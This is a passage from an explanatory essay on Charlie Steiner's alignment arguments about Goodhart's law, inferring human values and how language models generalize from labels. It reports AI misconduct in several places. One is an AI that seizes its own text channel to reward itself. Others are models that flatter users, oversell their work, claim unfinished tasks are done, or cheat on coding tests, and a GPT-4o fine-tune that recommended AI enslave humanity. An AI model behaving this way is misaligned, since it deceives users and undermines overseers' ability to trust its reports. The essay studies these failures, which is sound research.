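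Steiner objects that humans have no such true values. They are physical systems, and anyone inferring what they want must decide which atoms belong to the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the results to new situations. Different decisions lead to different values. Two observers could agree on all the raw data, yet one might say that a reluctant heroin addict wants heroin, and the other that the addict doesn't want it and is struggling with a craving. Steiner had made a similar point with the example of a smoker in a short talk, *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*.

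He therefore restated Goodhart's law as a conflict between interpretations of human values, in which making the world extremely good according to one interpretation often makes it bad according to others. If an AI adopted the first observer's view and gave the addict unlimited heroin, the second observer would call the result a disaster.

Some interpretations are still better than others. Steiner calls a preference "competent" if assuming that someone has it helps predict what they do across many contexts. In his example, trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they brought from their pool, and the dolphins started hoarding trash and tearing it into smaller pieces. The trainers' behaviour makes far more sense if they wanted a clean pool than if they wanted one full of small pieces of trash. So we don't need a complete theory of what the trainers valued to safely say that the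 scheme failed.

In less obvious cases, Steiner wants the AI to be cautious. Suppose it has ten models of what a person likes to eat. Nine of them rate a strange new meal 2 out of 10, and the last rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that went by the average would choose this meal over one that all ten models rated 9. Averaging would be reasonable if one model were true and the AI didn't know which, but Steiner thinks none of them is true. He thinks a huge disagreement means the AI has gone beyond the situations where the models are useful. He would give more weight to the pessimistic models and have the AI avoid pushing the world into such situations.

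In 2018 Steiner had called the intended concept a very small target. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the target is a "fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us", and an AI could succeed by landing anywhere inside it. There may be no single right way to generalize from the labels, only better and worse ones. The labelling hypothesis is still a bad one, because an AI that gets people to press a button whether or not they like the result violates their preferences on most interpretations and models them in a way they would object to. This hypothesis fits the labels best, but that no longer counts in its favour, because Steiner isn't looking for the model that predicts people best.

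This gives designers a goal but not a way to reach it. The AI has to learn which interpretations people would accept, and it can only do that by interpreting people. Steiner admits that this is self-referential but thinks it is acceptable. He credits many of the central ideas to Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher.

### Objections

A commenter on the first post of the sequence pointed out that Steiner's arguments were all about the difficulty of inferring values and didn't show that no good answer existed. No agent-like model describes a human perfectly, but the commenter found that claim boring and thought Steiner needed to show that none even came close. Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against the assumption that humans have a utility function that one can use to check the AI's results. He wanted to know how to talk about misalignment without such a standard. The commenter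 was still confused, since Steiner seemed to be calling this assumption wrong because it was hard to apply. Steiner accepted that he needed to be clearer.

The objection is fair. The example of the addict is a better argument than the list of difficulties, because the two observers can agree on all the data and still disagree about what the addict wants. Someone who believes in true values could still say that one observer is right for reasons that go beyond the data, but an AI that learned only from the data couldn't tell which one.

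Another commenter didn't mind if preferences varied with the environment. A person might want apples in the ancestral environment, Doritos today and simulated wafers in a transhuman future, and an AI could check which environment the person was in before serving the food. Steiner answered that people don't have coherent preferences even within one environment. A designer who builds a person's values out of smaller, local ones must at some point infer the smallest ones from behaviour, which raises the same problems.

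In a later discussion, someone argued that if there is no fact about what a person wants overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with that person, and so no alignment problem. But the example of the dolphin trainers suggests that even if people lack a unique set of values, some outcomes can still be failures on every reasonable interpretation of what they want. The objection is harder to answer where people are divided. Steiner's example is whether it would be good for someone to upload their mind to a computer if the process destroys the original. He suspects that whether people accepted an AI's answer would depend on whether they trusted its moral authority.

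Steiner's advice to stay where the interpretations agree may also be hard to follow. A reader commented on *Goodhart: Endgame* that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want advanced AI to invent new technologies. Steiner had said he would trust a good AI to look at the really strange situations and avoid them, but it can do that only if a more familiar option is available.

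## Language models and the question of which generalization is learned

Critics could reply that Steiner describes an ordinary problem in machine learning. Every learner has to generalize from its examples to new cases, and engineers keep making learners better at this. An AI capable enough to be dangerous would have to generalize very well, so perhaps it would also generalize from examples of good behaviour as people do.

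A commenter made this case in 2019 under Steiner's post *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. Armstrong had proposed that an AI collect people's simple preferences, such as "A is better than B", and combine them into a utility function. Steiner liked the plan but thought it had too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition had improved when researchers replaced such parts with bigger models and more computing power, and he suspected that value learning might improve the same way. But he doubted that training for prediction would be enough, because human values appear only at a level of description above biology and below population statistics, and training an AI purely to predict would push it towards a lower level.

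### Three ways to generalize well

The commenter asked why Steiner was so confident. Human brains differ in how they encode the world, but a visitor to a foreign country can still learn the local people's values reasonably well. The AI wouldn't have to generalize perfectly either, if it could tell when its models might not apply and ask for clarification.

Steiner answered that the level of description matters more as technology improves. Today, wanting to be healthy and wanting to keep one's organs in a certain state may lead to the same choices, but if people could become cyborgs, someone who wanted to be healthy might agree while someone who wanted to keep their organs would refuse. He thought the visitor succeeds by learning which concepts the locals use. A visitor who saw only a snippet of their behaviour and couldn't talk to them would do much worse, and many value-learning schemes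 put the AI in that position.

Steiner also denied that generalization is purely a property of the algorithm. He gave the example of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It helps image networks because it favours smooth boundaries between categories, which engineers know real categories usually have. The commenter replied that such knowledge could also come from other tasks, and that machine learning had never needed special methods for human preferences, since recognising objects already means learning how people prefer to categorise images.

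Steiner distinguished three possible meanings of "generalize well" for an AI trained on human answers to moral questions. The AI might predict answers to more questions of the same kind, which is what most image classifiers do. It might predict people's answers to new kinds of questions. Or it might give better answers than the people who supplied the training data, much as a program can learn from human demonstrations to play Atari games at a superhuman level.

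Steiner illustrated the difference between familiar and new questions with a system that learns to convert the numbers 0 to 20 into binary. The number 21 is outside the training set, but its binary form, 10101, has five digits, like those of 16 to 20. The binary form of 33 is 100001, and no number in the training set has six binary digits. A system could do very well on numbers up to 20 without having learned anything that would give it the right answer for 33.

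Getting better answers than the trainers gave is harder still, because the labels are no longer the standard of success. Steiner noted that programs that do this often contain a model of the human expert, which engineers usually write by hand. The commenter thought an AI could do this by finding every generalization that seemed reasonable, inventing cases where they gave different answers, and asking about those cases until it was confident of what people wanted.

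Steiner didn't trust people to answer such questions well. They contradict themselves about unfamiliar situations, and sometimes say foolish things to protect their self-image. The questions the AI was most uncertain about might become the ones people found hardest, and the AI would then treat their guesses as strong evidence. The commenter called this a new objection and argued that it was still a problem of generalization, since people's moral intuitions also become unreliable in situations far from everyday life.

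Ordinary progress won't necessarily solve Steiner's problem, even though the commenter may be right that all of this counts as generalization. Progress in predicting labels could make the problem worse, because the AI would also get better at predicting the labellers' mistakes, which is what gives the labelling hypothesis its advantage.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that people care about far more than their actions can demonstrate, but that their values are rationally connected, so an AI can infer some of them from others. For example, an AI that knows someone wants to catch a train and that the usual road is closed can infer that they would want to leave early, even if it has never seen them do so. Such inferences would considerably narrow the generalizations the AI could learn. But it would still have to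 infer the first few values from behaviour while working out how rational people are, and doing both at once is hard, as with the driver without a seatbelt.

### Giving the AI a language

Steiner had meanwhile considered whether language could supply the right concepts. In *The Artificial Intentional Stance* (2019), he promised to look at whether one could solve AI safety by prompting GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the question "What does the human want?" He went on to examine a more elaborate scheme, meant to prevent what he called alien concepts, which match the training examples but generalize differently from human concepts.

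The AI would learn to compress both sentences and its observations of the world into the same abstract code, and to reconstruct them from it. A smaller set of situations paired with descriptions would teach it to translate between the two. Since the word "dog" is common in text, the AI would have reason to form a concept that also picks out dogs in the world. Steiner hoped the same would happen with "human values". Designers could then describe a good future in English, find the direction in the code that matched the description, and have the AI choose actions that moved the world in that direction.

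*Natural language alignment*, a later proposal in the same spirit, reports a common objection to such schemes, that a command contains too few bits of information to specify what people want. The hope is that the AI's understanding of language will supply the rest, as the ancient Roman's knowledge of horses supplied it for "equus".

A commenter objected that Steiner's AI would take control of the channel through which it received text. If its goal was to receive the sentence "you did what we wanted", the surest way was to send itself that sentence. Steiner agreed that this was a serious problem and traced it to the use of examples that pair situations with text, because the most accurate way to predict the text is to model the keyboard that produced it.

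But he thought the rest of the training would have the opposite effect. In ordinary language, a world in which the AI had seized its text channel would match a sentence like "A swarm of nanomachines has been released to protect the text channel", not one about people's values being satisfied. An AI that had learned how language usually corresponds to the world would therefore not rate the seizure as success. While writing this reply, Steiner noticed that with unlimited computing power, even an AI trained without labels would learn the physical connection between the text and the keyboard, but he wasn't sure how much that mattered.

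Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with the general idea of giving an AI common sense and then instructions it would interpret correctly. Shah expected ordinary research to provide the common sense, and thought the hard part was using it to convey instructions, though this might be as simple as writing them in English. An AI that understood what people meant would also understand that they didn't want it to take an instruction to extremes. But Shah noted that the scheme didn't protect against Goodhart's law. Steiner also thought the scheme might help an AI turn "Charlie wants to go to the gym" into sensible actions, but doubted that it would model people as they want to be modelled. A search for extremely good futures would also heavily strain concepts learned from ordinary text.

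### Koalas, values and GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, brought few-shot learning into everyday use. A user could put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model would often continue the pattern without further training. One LessWrong post treated the need for these examples as an alignment problem, because the model had to infer what the user was asking for.

A commenter thought this showed how much the worry had shrunk. People used to argue that human values were too complicated for any machine to acquire by accident. Now they were worried about programming by example, a standard topic in machine learning, and there was already a large literature on combining unlabelled data with a few labels.

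Steiner replied that the complexity of values had never been an obstacle to prediction. A detailed physical model of some people would contain everything about their values and predict their behaviour very well. The hard part is pointing to the values inside the model, and labels don't solve this if the AI treats them as one more thing to predict.

The commenter replied that a network trained on many animals, but no marsupials, can learn to recognise koalas with a little more training because it has already learned useful components. Human values might be harder to locate, but the difference seemed to the commenter to be one of degree. Steiner largely accepted this and said that koalas had the same problem. Given enough computing power, a system would predict the label "koala" better by modelling the physical process that produces the label than by using the concept of a koala. Today's systems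 lack the computing power to do that. Steiner compared them to a wooden bridge whose design is certain to fail at some larger, unknown size.

The commenter pointed out that if both concepts classify every koala correctly, they get the same score. The AI could keep both, ask about cases where they differ, or act only where they agree. The commenter is right when the labels are clean, but Steiner's argument depends on labelling mistakes that the physical model can predict. Steiner also didn't show that training would remove the ordinary concept. A model could use that concept to reason about koalas and use its knowledge of labellers only to predict labels.

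Language models seem to have many ordinary human concepts. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that training on a vast amount of human writing plausibly gives them human-like representations, since they have to learn early on what people mean by words like "honesty" and "harmlessness". This counts against Steiner's 2018 claim that the AI's model would contain no exact counterpart of the human concept, or at least makes a close counterpart more likely.

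*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* asks whether GPT-4's ability to judge outcomes nearly as well as ordinary people weakens the case that specifying human values is hard. It distinguishes this ability from mere understanding, because an AI that understood values might still lie about them or stay silent, while GPT-4 answers moral questions in a form that designers can use. A critic replied that GPT-4's ability was unsurprising and therefore weak evidence. The critic thought trouble would come if someone found a "generally moral" direction inside GPT-4 and had a powerful AI push the world in that direction, which is very close to the scheme Steiner had examined.

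### When the reason for an example changes the lesson

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model can learn an unexpected lesson from narrow examples. They trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the original model never gave misaligned answers, but the trained model did about 20% of the time, for instance by recommending that AI enslave humanity.

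The examples fit at least two kinds of assistant, one that writes insecure code and one that is malicious in general, and training moved the model partly towards the second. More varied examples didn't prevent this shift. The shift was much weaker when the researchers used only 500 of the examples and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same.

In a control experiment, the assistant's code was the same, but the users asked for insecure code and explained, for example, that they needed it for a computer security class. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the same questions. Training on the code alone would have had the same effect with both datasets, so the apparent reason for the insecure code affected what the model learned. The toy AI of 2018 had no comparable information, because its classifier received only situations and labels.

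Two papers from later in 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, turn this effect into a training method. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. When they included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English, still in capitals. The method also reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues applied it to programming solutions that passed their tests by cheating. Models told to cheat during training cheated less afterwards than models trained on the same solutions without the instruction.

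These models may not be reasoning about their trainers' intentions at all, even if they seem to be. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. For example, if the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, training on one changes the model little. The method also requires someone to name the unwanted trait beforehand, just as the researchers who retrained image networks had to know that backgrounds were the problem. Designers could try telling a model that fallible people chose its examples, but neither paper tested whether this would keep it from learning the labelling hypothesis.

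### Learning what people approve of

The flashing lights in Steiner's 2018 post made people press a button. OpenAI unintentionally did something similar in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. The model became excessively flattering and encouraged bad ideas, as Lambert recounts in a lecture on training with human feedback, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Neither its offline evaluations nor its trials with users had caught the problem. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the ratings had weakened another training signal that had been limiting flattery.

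The users presumably meant to mark good answers, but the model learned to produce whatever answers they would mark. This supports Steiner's worry about systems that optimize for labels. It is weaker evidence that a model would prefer the labelling hypothesis when both readings fit, because OpenAI was directly rewarding approval, and users approved of flattery more often. The failure was also easy for users to see, unlike one by an AI that had learned to satisfy them completely.

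More capable models still show milder versions of this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. Those are the tasks where an evaluator would find it hardest to tell good work from work that only looks good.

A model might recognise, if asked, that misleading its users is harmful, but still mislead them in the middle of a task. Steiner warned in 2018 that designers would need to connect an AI's understanding of people to its motivation.

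### Steiner on language models

Steiner returned to these questions in several short posts in December 2022. By then, companies were training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Steiner applied his 2018 argument to this method. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes his conclusion that a model trained this way does anything it has found will win a person's approval, including deceiving them.

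For the language models of the time, Steiner preferred a method he called conditioning. In *Take 13*, he describes putting people's ratings in front of pieces of text and training a model to predict what comes next. A user can ask for good text by starting the prompt with a high rating. The model imitates text that people rated highly rather than searching for whatever would get the highest rating, so it is less likely to discover the equivalent of flashing lights. But the standard is still human approval, and Steiner thought both methods had problems for AI that acts in the real world.

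Steiner didn't think that progress in language models had settled how they should generalize. In a later comment, he wrote that researchers didn't yet have a good grasp of how to use human feedback to make models generalize to situations that people themselves can't navigate. He suggested an experiment in which researchers leave most of the text about some technology out of a model's training data, then test whether feedback from non-experts helps the model predict that text better than the non-experts could alone.

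Researchers can score this experiment because the missing text shows what experts wrote. Steiner has since argued that ethics, unlike science, doesn't "hit back" when an AI is wrong. An AI could honestly mistake people's systematic flaws for their values, and those same flaws would lead them to approve of the result.
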